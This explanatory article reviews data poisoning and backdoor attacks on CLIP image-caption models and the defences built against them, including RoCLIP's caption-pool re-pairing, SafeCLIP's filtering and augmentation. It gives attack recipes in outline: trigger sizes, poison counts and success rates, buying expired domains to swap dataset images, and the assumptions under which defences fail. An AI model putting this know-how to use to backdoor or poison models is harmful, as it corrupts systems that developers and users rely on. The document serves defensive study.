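# Robust contrastive pretraining as a defence against data poisoning: how it works and where it is expected to fail

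## What is contrastive pretraining, and how can a few false pairs corrupt it?

Contrastive language-image pretraining (CLIP) trains a model to match images with text, using a very large collection of images from the web and their captions. It is called pretraining because it produces a general-purpose model that developers can use as it is or build into other systems.

Nobody checks the captions by hand, so someone who puts a few images with false captions on the web can teach the model an error of their choosing, an attack called data poisoning. Robust contrastive pretraining is a family of defences that change the training objective or procedure so that such pairs have little influence. The main examples, RoCLIP, SafeCLIP, Semantic Shield and OTCCLIP, all modify the same standard training method.

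### How CLIP learns

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced that recipe at OpenAI. A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length, so pictures and captions can be compared directly. Radford and colleagues first tried training the model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly. They then gave it the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption, which made learning about four times as efficient as the better of their word-predicting versions.

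Each training step uses a batch of N image-caption pairs. The encoders produce N image vectors and N caption vectors, each scaled to length one. The training program computes the similarity of every image with every caption and puts the results in an N × N table. The N diagonal entries compare each image with the caption it came with on the web, and the other N² − N entries compare it with another image's caption. Training adjusts both encoders so that the diagonal entries rise and the others fall.

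The contrastive loss, also known as InfoNCE, turns this aim into a number to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_j^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}\;-\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_k^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}$$

Here $z_j^I$ is the vector of image $j$ and $z_k^T$ the vector of caption $k$. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which for vectors of length one equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the model learns during training, and a smaller $\tau$ makes small differences in similarity count for more. The first sum is over the images, and the fraction is the probability that the model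 assigns to an image's own caption out of the N captions in the batch. The second sum does the same for each caption, with the N images as the candidates.

Suppose a batch has four image-caption pairs and the temperature is 0.07, the value from which Radford and colleagues started. A photo of a cat has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of the other three. The model then gives the right caption a probability of about 85%, and the photo's term in the first sum, before averaging, is about 0.16. Now suppose the photo came with a caption about a plane, and the caption about a cat belongs to another image in the batch. The similarities are unchanged, but the formula now treats the plane caption as the right answer. That caption's probability is only about 5%, so the photo's term rises to about 3.0. Training lowers this term by moving the cat photo towards the plane caption and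 away from the cat caption.

Nothing in the formula depends on whether a caption is true. That is deliberate, in a sense: it let Radford and colleagues train on 400 million pairs from the web, in batches of 32,768, without paying anyone to label an image. Honest mistakes among so many pairs mostly point in different directions. An attacker's pairs all point in the same one. (How strongly the loss weights a mismatched pair against the clean ones is a separate matter, and the defences depend on it.)

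Researchers judge the finished model in two ways. In zero-shot classification, they write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and encode them. The model assigns an image to the class whose caption is most similar to it. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly this way, without further training. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. In a linear probe, researchers freeze the image encoder and train a linear classifier on its vectors, using labelled images. A linear probe doesn't use the text encoder, so a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

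### Two attacks and one set of assumptions

Targeted poisoning is an attack on one particular image. The attacker might take one photo of a cat and plant several copies of it, each with a different caption about planes. If the attack works, the trained model classifies that photo as a plane and still recognises other cats.

A backdoor works on any image that carries a chosen mark, called the trigger. The attacker might add the same small checkerboard square to many unrelated pictures and give them all captions about bananas. If the model learns to connect the square with bananas, it will classify a photo of a dog, a street or a face as a banana whenever the square appears.

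In both cases, training can lower the loss by moving the image towards the captions or the captions towards the image. The attacker wants the image to move. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that this is the easier change when one image is paired with many different captions, because only the image's vector has to move.

Most work on defences gives the attacker much the same powers. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), which introduced RoCLIP, assumes the attacker can add a small number of pairs to the training data. The attacker may also know the model's structure, the training algorithm and its settings, but cannot change the training. The attacker wants the model to keep classifying all other images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test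 will not reveal the attack. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) assumes the defender controls the training but does not know which pairs are false, how many there are, what the trigger looks like or which class the attacker has chosen.

The limit on the number of false pairs varies from paper to paper. The RoCLIP paper allows up to 1% of the dataset, or 30,000 pairs in 3 million. Its successor, *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), which introduced SafeCLIP, sets the limit at 0.05% for targeted poisoning and 0.15% for backdoors, or 1,500 and 4,500 pairs in 3 million. Some published attacks assume that the attacker also controls the training process, as when a developer downloads a finished model from an untrusted source. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching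 and Alignment* (2025), which introduced OTCCLIP, explicitly excludes those attacks, and changing the training method would probably do little to stop an attacker who controls it. Other attacks stay within these limits but choose their pairs more carefully, such as those in *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which rely on plausible captions.

All of this work uses two measures, the poison rate and the attack success rate. The poison rate is the share of training pairs that are poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of targeted or triggered test inputs that the trained model assigns to the attacker's class. For a backdoor, the experimenter can measure this rate fairly precisely by putting the trigger on thousands of test images. In targeted poisoning, each attempt targets one image and either succeeds or fails. With 32 attempts, one more success raises the rate by about three percentage points,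 so small differences between these rates mean little.

### The first demonstration

Carlini and Terzis were the first to show that these attacks work on CLIP, which they did by adapting existing attacks on ordinary image classifiers. They trained CLIP models from scratch on two collections of captioned web images: Conceptual Captions (CC3M), with 3 million pairs, and a 15-million-pair subset of the photo collection YFCC. Training ran for 30 passes over the data, with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, as the image encoder.

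For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis picked a random photo and a random ImageNet class, added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs, and repeated this across 32 models. With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in CC3M, a poison rate of 0.0001%, the model put the photo in the attacker's class 40% of the time under zero-shot classification. A random guess among 1,000 classes would succeed 0.1% of the time. At the same poison rate in the larger dataset, or 15 pairs in 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis compare this with an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on both labelled and unlabelled images. That attack needed a poison rate of 0.1%, a thousand times higher.

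The backdoor experiments needed more computing time. A targeted attack can go after several photos in one model, but in this design each model could hold only one backdoor, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each of three poison rates and used about 10,000 hours of GPU time. The trigger was a square of 16 by 16 pixels on images of 224 by 224, less than 1% of the area. At a poison rate of 0.01%, or 300 images out of 3 million, the attack succeeded 50% of the time with zero-shot classification. The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 0.0005%, which is probably an error, because its plot starts at 150 images, or 0.005%. No model poisoned with either attack had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images.

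They also measured the backdoor's effect on the image encoder. Two random photos typically had a similarity of about 0.1, which rose to 0.78 when both carried the trigger. The encoder had learned to place pictures with the square close together, almost regardless of what else was in them.

The linear probe failed under targeted poisoning exactly when zero-shot classification did, but with a backdoor, zero-shot classification could be vulnerable when the linear probe was not. Carlini and Terzis left the reason as an open question. A low backdoor success rate in a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the same model is safe in zero-shot use.

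Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments several years later and found the attacks at least as strong. Many links in CC3M had died by then, so they could download only 2.3 million of its pairs. At a poison rate of 0.01%, or roughly 230 pairs, both backdoor and targeted poisoning had a 100% success rate with a ResNet-50. The targeted figure seems to rest on a single randomly chosen photo, so it is weaker evidence than the backdoor figure. The clean zero-shot accuracy of these models on ImageNet was about 17%, against 76.2% for OpenAI's best model. Researchers usually study poisoning on models this small because training even one takes around 100 GPU hours.

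The attack also works faster than attacks on ordinary supervised classifiers, which need several passes over the data. In their work on SafeCLIP, Yang and colleagues found that at a poison rate of 0.01%, they could no longer separate poisoned pairs from clean ones by similarity after one pass. A defence that looks for false pairs only once the model is well trained would therefore come too late.

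It is unclear whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset (the poison rate) matters more. Carlini and Terzis kept the number at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. The backdoor stayed about equally strong, as measured by the similarity between triggered images. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed about as strong in datasets of up to 1 million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million. This suggests that above some threshold number of poisoned pairs, adding clean data does not dilute the attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found something similar for language models of up to 13 billion parameters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The targeted results point the other way, since 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million did worse than 3 in 3 million, although the two datasets differ in more than size. A poison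 rate can therefore be misleading without the number of poisoned pairs.

Larger models were also easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis never succeeded with a model of 1 million parameters, sometimes succeeded at 5 million, and succeeded consistently at 30 million. They did not test larger models.

### How false pairs reach the training data

All of these experiments start with the poisoned pairs already in the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could put them there. With image-caption data an outsider can, because of how the datasets are distributed. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage anyone from publishing hundreds of millions of pictures, so the publisher usually releases a list of web addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download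 the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the web domains have expired, and whoever buys one can choose which pictures later downloads will get from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would have cost $60 to control around 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of LAION-400M, an open dataset of about 400 million pairs.

An attacker who buys domains has less power than the attacker in the earlier experiments, because the captions are fixed in the list and only the pictures can change. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this limit matters by swapping 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. The targeted attack succeeded 60% of the time at a poison rate of 0.00025%. They tested only one model, but the result is important evidence because the dataset is more than a hundred times larger than CC3M.

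They also searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already done this, and found none. Deliberate poisoning of web data has since become more common, though the documented cases have other targets. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI run to tie up web crawlers or feed them false text. They found it in Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many training sets derive, and found one such page in a released training set for language models. They also mention Nightshade, a tool artists use to alter their pictures to disrupt image generators, which was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated from simulations that about 0.13% of attempts to plant a comment on a web page would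 end up in a language model's training data after the usual filtering. These crawling and filtering results concern text, and image-caption pairs pass through different filters, so the 0.13% estimate does not carry over to them.

A backdoor can even arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found that CC3M contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, about 0.03% of the data, all with the same caption. They reconstructed the visual pattern that a model had learned from these pictures and pasted it onto ImageNet photos. Their own model then classified the photos as the cake 92% of the time. In a public model that others had trained on a related dataset of 12 million pairs, a pattern recovered the same way worked 99% of the time.

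The direct remedy for swapped pictures is to check each image against a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish hashes. However, the check also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so anyone who enforces the check loses most of the dataset. The check also can't detect pairs that were already false when the publisher recorded the hashes.

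## Why might a change in training limit what poisoned pairs can do?

A poisoned pair's effect on a CLIP model depends on how strongly training pulls its image and caption together, and on whether other pairs change the encoders in the same way. The contrastive loss pulls a poisoned image and caption together unusually strongly. Early in training, though, clean pairs have an advantage because they outnumber poisoned ones, and most of the defences try to act while it lasts.

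### The pull on a single pair

Take one image in a batch, and leave aside the averaging factor of 1/2N. Let $s_k$ be the image's similarity with caption $k$, $s_+$ its similarity with the caption it came with, and $p$ the probability that the model gives to that caption. The image's term in the loss is then

$$\ell = -\log p = -\frac{s_+}{\tau} + \log\sum_{k}\exp(s_k/\tau)$$

The derivative with respect to $s_+$ shows how fast the loss falls as the image and its caption move closer. The first part contributes $-1/\tau$. The second contributes $\exp(s_+/\tau)/\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)$, which is just $p$, divided by $\tau$. Together they give

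$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_+} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) derives the same expression and shows that each of the other captions has a derivative of $p_k/\tau$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to that caption. The pull towards an image's own caption therefore equals the combined push away from all the others. The second half of the CLIP loss, which matches each caption to its image, has the same form but its own $p$.

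The ordinary loss pulls hardest on the pairs that fit worst, and a poisoned pair, such as a cat photo with a caption about planes, fits very badly. Suppose the model has learned a clean pair well and gives the right caption a probability of 0.9. The pull from that pair is 0.1/τ, or about 1.4 at a temperature τ of 0.07. If the model gives a poisoned pair's caption a probability of 0.01, the pull is 0.99/τ, or about 14, which is roughly ten times as strong.

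The direction of the pull also matters. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the gradient for the image's vector, which is the direction and size of the change that training makes to it. This gradient has the same factor of (1 − p)/τ. It points towards the image's own caption and away from a weighted average of the other captions, in which the most similar captions weigh most. In the earlier example of a cat photo with a plane caption, in a batch that also held a genuine cat caption, the cat caption accounts for about 90% of the push away from other captions. So training on that pair also weakens the photo's association with cats.

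With clean data this emphasis is useful, because the pairs that fit badly are the ones the model can still learn from. Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views* that it becomes harmful when some of the pairs are false. They were considering accidental errors, such as a video with an unrelated soundtrack, and proposed a modified loss with an adjustable setting, q. When q is near 0, the loss behaves like the ordinary contrastive loss. At q = 1, the pull on a pair is proportional to $\exp(s_+/\tau)$, so it grows as the pair fits better. At a temperature of 0.07, a pair with similarity 0.3 would then get about 17 times the pull of a pair with similarity 0.1.

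The drawback is that this also affects difficult true pairs, such as an unusual photo with an accurate caption, because they have low similarity too. In practice, Chuang and colleagues compromise by using values of q between 0.1 and 0.5. Every defence that relies on how well an image and its caption match has some version of this trade-off.

### Why poisoned pairs lag at first

At the start of training the encoders are random, so in a batch of 512 each caption gets a probability p of around 1/512. Every pair, true or false, therefore has a pull (1 − p)/τ close to 1/τ. True and false pairs differ in how their pulls add up.

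RoCLIP relies on the similarity between image and caption rising more slowly in poisoned pairs than in clean ones early in training. Yang and colleagues attribute this lag to differences in how the pairs' gradients align. Pairs from the same category resemble one another, so their gradients point in similar directions. Thousands of cat photos with cat captions change the encoders in much the same way, and the similarity within each of these pairs rises quickly. Other pairs do little to bring a cat photo and a plane caption closer together, so the similarity within that pair rises more slowly.

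A rough calculation shows why the lag might not last. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 clean pairs about cats and 15 poisoned pairs that link one cat photo to planes. At the start, the clean pairs have about 670 times the total pull of the poisoned ones. Once the model gives the clean captions a probability of 0.9, their total pull has dropped tenfold while the poisoned pairs still pull at almost full strength, so the ratio falls to about 67 to 1. The calculation is crude because the two groups don't compete directly. A large network can fit the clean cat pairs and also treat one photo as an exception, which makes the attack easier.

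The lag is important, but there is little direct evidence for it. Yang and colleagues use the form of the loss to argue that gradients align, but they don't measure the alignment. They plot a training run that includes 15 copies of a deer photo with captions about trucks. For most clean images, the most similar caption in a random pool came from the right category, whereas the deer photo's most similar captions did not come from the truck category. However, that run used RoCLIP, so it shows the defence at work and is only weak evidence about ordinary training.

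An experiment in the paper's appendix is more informative. Yang and colleagues measured image-caption similarities at the first pass over the data, when they found the gap between clean and poisoned pairs to be largest. Knowing which pairs were poisoned, they set a similarity cut-off that would remove 75% of them and counted how many clean pairs it would also remove. If similarity carried no information about poisoning, the cut-off would remove 75% of the clean pairs too. It would have removed 15.7% of them at a poison rate of 0.005% and 44.3% at 0.01%, so the poisoned pairs did tend to have lower similarity, but not by enough to make a good filter. At 0.1%, it would have removed 98.3% of the clean pairs, because most of them had lower similarity than many of the poisoned ones.

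As mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues judged the two groups inseparable in their SafeCLIP work after one ordinary pass at a poison rate of 0.01%. That is compatible with the result just described if "inseparable" means that no cut-off is good enough to use.

The lag may not exist for backdoors. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which introduced a method for repairing CLIP models after training, reports that in ordinary pretraining the similarity of backdoored pairs rose much faster than that of clean pairs. Li, Koren and colleagues had found the same pattern in ordinary image classifiers in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). They ran nine backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, and in all nine the loss on backdoored images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. In six, the loss on backdoored images was almost zero after two passes through the data. They poisoned 10% of the data,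 far more than anyone assumes for CLIP, but they argue that the pattern is inherent in backdoors because a trigger that was hard to learn would need many more poisoned images to work.

RoCLIP's account of the gradients can also explain this if it is applied to the poisoned pairs. All the pairs in a backdoor attack link the same small square to captions about the same class, so they reinforce one another as the cat pairs do. Enough of them form a simple category of their own. Copies of a single photo in a targeted attack are even more alike. Poisoned pairs therefore probably lag only while they are few, and the number at which they stop lagging may be lower for an easy trigger. The contradiction matters in practice because Li and colleagues' defence isolates the examples a model learns fastest, while RoCLIP and SafeCLIP act against pairs that fit poorly.

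### Four ways to intervene

The gradient for an image depends only on the caption the image moves towards, the captions it moves away from, and the factor that sets the size of the step. The defences change one or more of these, or change the encoders' inputs.

In some or all passes, RoCLIP and OTCCLIP train an image against the most similar caption in a random pool instead of the one it came with. This re-pairing can leave a strong pull on a poisoned image, but the pull should now be towards captions that describe the image.

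SafeCLIP doesn't apply the image-caption loss to pairs whose image and caption match poorly, so training doesn't pull the two together. It still trains on those images and captions separately, using a single-modality contrastive loss, which compares images only with images and texts only with texts. This loss can't teach the model a false link between an image and a caption.

A gentler option is to reduce a pair's weight. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) uses a language model to list features that should be visible if a caption is true, such as paws for a caption about a dog. It then multiplies each pair's loss by a score for how well parts of the image match these features. In the example above, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the poisoned pair would still have the stronger pull unless its weight were about a tenth of the clean pair's or less.

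The fourth intervention, data augmentation, applies to all pairs alike, so nobody has to judge which are false. The training program randomly crops, flips, blurs or recolours each image, and swaps, replaces or deletes words in each caption. The encoders then rarely receive exactly the same poisoned pair twice, and a crop may cut off a trigger in the corner. In a small test on 100,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues found that augmentation alone reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5%, and that of a backdoor from 42.3% to 0.33%. They use it to support re-pairing, because it did not stop the targeted attack completely.

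### What the defences take for granted

Re-pairing, withholding the loss and reducing a pair's weight all depend on such a judgement, which the program makes from the pairs themselves. Four things must be true for the judgement to be correct and made in time.

1. A poisoned image and its caption visibly disagree, while most clean pairs agree. This is the mismatch assumption. An attacker can make it false by choosing images and captions that plausibly belong together, for instance by putting a trigger on pictures that really do show the chosen class. It can also fail without any help from the attacker, because many honest web captions don't describe what is in the picture. Ishmam and Thomas expect their method to do less well on charts and abstract text, where there are no clear visual features to check. Finally, a pair may disagree in a way that the defence can't measure. *Pre-training CLIP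 against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* makes this criticism of RoCLIP and SafeCLIP: a single vector for a whole image captures its main subject and can miss a small inconsistency.

2. Poisoned pairs are few compared with the clean pairs that contradict them. This becomes false if the attacker plants enough pairs to form a category of their own, or perhaps if the attacker picks a subject that has few clean pairs. Yang and colleagues report that at a poison rate of 0.5%, SafeCLIP could not separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. A low number doesn't make the pairs harmless, though. In *CleanCLIP*, 75 backdoored pairs among 3 million gave an attack success rate of 95% in an undefended model, a much stronger result than the 50% that Carlini and Terzis obtained with 300.

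3. The model can recognise a mismatch before it has learned the poison. A model with random encoders can't recognise anything, and ordinary training teaches it the meaning of captions and the attacker's error at the same time. SafeCLIP therefore starts with single-modality training, followed by one pass of the image-caption loss at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). Yang and colleagues tested how much that single pass matters, at a poison rate of 0.05%. Without it, about 12% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set, the part of the data that gets the full image-caption loss. With one pass the figure was 0.09%, and with two it was back up to about 7%. So there is a usable window, but a narrow one. A trigger that the model learns faster than ordinary concepts could close it. A larger model might do so too, given that Carlini and Terzis found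 larger models easier to backdoor, although it might also learn to recognise mismatches sooner.

4. The model has to train on the poison repeatedly before the error takes hold. If so, a defence can afford to let some poisoned pairs through. The RoCLIP paper makes this claim, and RoCLIP's standard setting uses re-pairing in only one pass out of three, with the ordinary loss in the other two. The SafeCLIP paper, from the same group, contradicts it: training once on the poisoned pairs can be enough, so a defence should keep nearly all of them out from the beginning.

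Part of the disagreement over repeated exposure may come from measuring exposure in passes over the dataset. If an attacker plants 50 copies of a photo, the model trains on it 50 times in a single pass. The number of copies multiplied by the number of passes is probably a better measure, and by that measure one pass over a heavily poisoned dataset is already repeated exposure. RoCLIP relies most on the premise that poisoning requires repeated exposure, because it regularly trains on every poisoned pair with the ordinary loss. SafeCLIP relies on it only for the few poisoned pairs that end up in its safe set.

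Planting more poisoned pairs makes the last three premises less likely to hold, because the pairs reinforce one another, the model learns them sooner, and it is trained on them more often in each pass. But planting more pairs also takes more work and increases the chance that someone notices. An attacker can break the mismatch assumption without planting extra pairs, by choosing them more carefully.

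## How does matching an image to a different caption break a poisoned pair?

RoCLIP and OTCCLIP re-pair images with new captions, and this defence depends on how well the current encoders choose those captions. If the encoders already place deer photos near captions about deer, they will match a deer photo that has a false caption about trucks to a deer caption, and training will move the photo towards that caption instead.

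### RoCLIP's caption pool

Searching millions of captions for every image would take too long, so RoCLIP searches a smaller pool of caption vectors. The pool is about 2% of the dataset's size, or 20,000 vectors for the million pairs in Yang and colleagues' main experiments. It starts with random captions. After each batch, the training program adds that batch's captions and discards the same number of the oldest. With batches of 512, this replaces the whole pool about every 39 batches, while one pass over the data takes nearly 2,000 batches. An image's own caption is therefore rarely in the pool when the image comes up.

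A re-pairing step goes as follows.

1. The program augments each image and caption in the batch.
2. It encodes each image and finds the pool caption whose vector is nearest. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is $2 - 2\langle z^I, z^T\rangle$, so the nearest caption is also the most similar one.
3. It computes the contrastive loss with these retrieved captions in place of the originals.
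4. It updates the encoders and the pool.

If $nn(j)$ denotes the caption retrieved for image $j$, the image half of the new loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_{nn(j)}^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_{nn(k)}^T\rangle/\tau)}$$

and the caption half changes in the same way. The wrong answers for each image are now the captions retrieved for the other images, so the batch's original captions drop out of the loss altogether.

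RoCLIP matches images to different captions only in every K-th pass, with K = 3 as standard. In a training run of 24 passes, the published algorithm does this in passes 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 24. The other 16 passes use the ordinary loss on the original pairs, with augmentation.

*Supervision Exists Everywhere* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) had already used a queue of 64,000 captions and a search for a nearby caption in DeCLIP, a method for training CLIP on less data. But DeCLIP starts its search from the original caption, looks for another with a similar meaning, and trains the image to match both. This would reinforce a poisoned pair, because the nearest neighbour of a truck caption is probably another truck caption, and training would pull the deer photo towards both. RoCLIP starts the search from the image and drops the original caption, and the defence depends on both changes.

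### A poisoned deer and a clean cat

In Yang and colleagues' training run, the deer photo is paired with false captions about trucks. During the first two passes, the ordinary loss pulls the photo towards those captions, while the encoders learn from clean pairs what deer and trucks look like.

In the third pass, the pool contains captions about both deer and trucks, since many unpoisoned captions mention trucks. Suppose the deer photo has a similarity of 0.25 with a caption about a deer, 0.15 with one about a horse and 0.10 with the closest truck caption. The program retrieves the deer caption, and training pulls the photo towards it. If the batch also contains a real truck photo that has retrieved a truck caption, training pushes the deer photo away from that caption. Re-pairing therefore works against the false link, whereas skipping the pair would leave the link unchanged.

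The retrieved caption can help even if it is wrong. Yang and colleagues report that poisoned images match either captions that suit the original picture or random ones. Random captions are likely to change from one match to the next, so their effects don't accumulate as those of the attacker's captions do.

The ordinary passes can move the deer photo too close to the truck captions. If its similarity with one of them rises above 0.25, the search retrieves that caption and re-pairing strengthens the poison. RoCLIP has no separate check for this. The defence might also hold at first and fail later. Yang and colleagues stopped at 24 passes partly because further training made the model more prone to poisoning.

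A clean photo of a cat asleep on a windowsill may have an accurate caption, but its nearest caption in the pool might be about a kitten on a sofa. The model still learns to associate the photo with cats, but in that pass it learns nothing about windowsills and something slightly false about sofas. Most clean images in that training run were matched to a caption from the right category, but that is a fairly loose standard.

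### Why keep the ordinary loss in two passes out of three?

With K = 3, most of the training still pulls poisoned images towards their false captions. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues planted 50 poisoned pairs for each target photo. Over 24 passes, an undefended model would train on those pairs 1,200 times, and RoCLIP reduces this only to 800. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, attacks using three poisoned pairs succeeded 40% of the time after only 90 exposures. The datasets differ, but a one-third cut in exposure is very unlikely to explain RoCLIP's protection.

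Yang and colleagues argue that an attack needs consistent training on the false pairs, and that re-pairing keeps interrupting it. They rely on augmentation to weaken the false link during the ordinary passes. Re-pairing also pulls the image away from its false caption, which probably matters more than the interruption, because interruption alone would still leave 800 exposures to strengthen the false link.

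It also makes sense not to re-pair in every pass, because re-pairing uses the model's current vectors to choose which caption to treat as correct, so it mostly reinforces what the model has already learned. The model learns which words go with which pictures from the original pairs. The earliest matches are close to random, and without the original captions the model would have little to correct them with.

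Yang and colleagues later argued that a single training pass can be enough for an attack. If so, the two ordinary passes before RoCLIP's first re-pairing look risky. The schedule may also make the results look better than they should. RoCLIP's experiments ran for 24 or 30 passes, both multiples of three, so by the published algorithm every run ends with a re-pairing pass. The attack success rate is therefore measured just after training that worked against the poison. Measuring it one pass earlier would show how far the false link recovers between re-pairing passes.

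### How much of the protection comes from the pool?

RoCLIP combines the pool with augmentation. Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to find out what each contributes. They trained on 100,000 pairs from CC3M for 30 passes, with 15 pairs for targeted poisoning and 90 for a backdoor. They measured ordinary performance with linear probes on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes.

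| Training | Targeted poisoning success | Backdoor success | CIFAR-10 linear probe | CIFAR-100 linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% | 37.4% |
| Augmentation only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% | 48.4% |
| Pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% | 36.5% |
| Pool and augmentation | 0% | 0% | 67.1% | 39.6% |

Augmentation alone removes nearly all of the backdoor's effect, so the pool can add very little. If Yang and colleagues tested 300 triggered images, as in their main experiment, 0.33% is one image and 0.67% is two.

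It makes sense that augmentation works so well here, because the model rarely trains on the trigger in the form that the attacker will use later. The trigger was a square of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner. A randomly placed crop that keeps 70% of the width and height of a 224-pixel image removes the square completely about 94% of the time. When part of the square survives, flipping can move it to the other side, resizing changes its dimensions, and the conversion to greyscale removes its colours.

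Cropping doesn't remove a trigger that covers the whole picture. Yang and colleagues tested two such triggers, Blended, which lays a faint pattern over the image, and WaNet, which warps it slightly. RoCLIP reduced Blended's success rate from 28% to 0.33% and WaNet's from 43.4% to 0.67%. But these tests used the pool and augmentation together, and the blurring or recolouring in augmentation could also disrupt such triggers. Testing augmentation alone would have been more informative for these triggers than it was for the small square.

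Augmentation helps less against targeted poisoning, where the whole photo acts as the trigger. It probably still makes the photo's exact pixels harder for the model to memorise. The features that survive cropping and recolouring, such as antlers and brown fur, also appear in other deer photos, and the clean pairs tie those features to captions about deer.

The pool's best result is the drop in attack success from 75% to 0% without augmentation, which is too large to be chance. The improvement over augmentation, from 12.5% to 0%, is much weaker evidence. If this experiment used 16 target photos, as the main one did, the difference is two photos. If the two versions were equally good and two of their 32 combined attacks succeeded, both successes would fall on the same version almost half the time.

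The pool and augmentation both work, but their effects overlap, so the combined result doesn't show how much each contributes. Judging by this experiment, a developer who already uses augmentation would gain little measurable protection from the pool and would lose 5.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 on CIFAR-100. The experiment may understate the pool's value against a stronger attack. With a million pairs and 50 poisoned pairs per photo, 12.5% of targeted attacks still succeeded against the full method, and it is unclear how augmentation alone would have done.

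Comparing RoCLIP with ordinary CLIP also makes RoCLIP's accuracy look better than it should. Li and colleagues note that the original CLIP used only random square crops and no changes to the text, so it could be improved without any defence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement they report in RoCLIP's linear-probe accuracy comes mainly from augmentation, so CLIP with the same augmentation is the fairer baseline.

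A model that only weakly connects images with captions may also be harder to poison, because it learns less from captions of any kind. The ablation can't show how much of the pool's effect comes from this, because its linear probes test only the image encoder.

### What a wrong match costs a clean pair

When a clean image retrieves an unsuitable caption, the defence replaces a good pair with a bad one, and the loss pulls the mismatched image and caption together. The model also doesn't learn to match the image with its own caption in that pass. If another image in the batch has retrieved a caption that would have suited the first image, training pushes the first image away from that caption.

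Pairing errors also matter when nobody has attacked the data. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) proposes fine-tuning trained CLIP models to make them forget both false pairs and cases where training pushed apart an image and caption that fit each other. Re-pairing images with different captions can introduce either error.

Matching works worst for rare subjects, because the pool may contain no suitable caption. In the experiment with 100,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues tried pools of 256, 2,048 and 21,845 captions, roughly 0.2%, 2% and 20% of the data. If a subject appears in 0.1% of captions and the pool is a random sample, the smallest pool has a 77% chance of containing no caption about that subject and the middle one has a 13% chance, while the largest will almost certainly contain some.

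Accuracy follows the same pattern. As the pool grew, linear-probe accuracy rose from 64.5% to 67.1% and then 67.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 34.9% to 39.6% and then 41.1% on CIFAR-100. Both attacks had a 0% success rate at all three pool sizes. This is only weak evidence that pool size doesn't affect protection, because all three runs also used augmentation.

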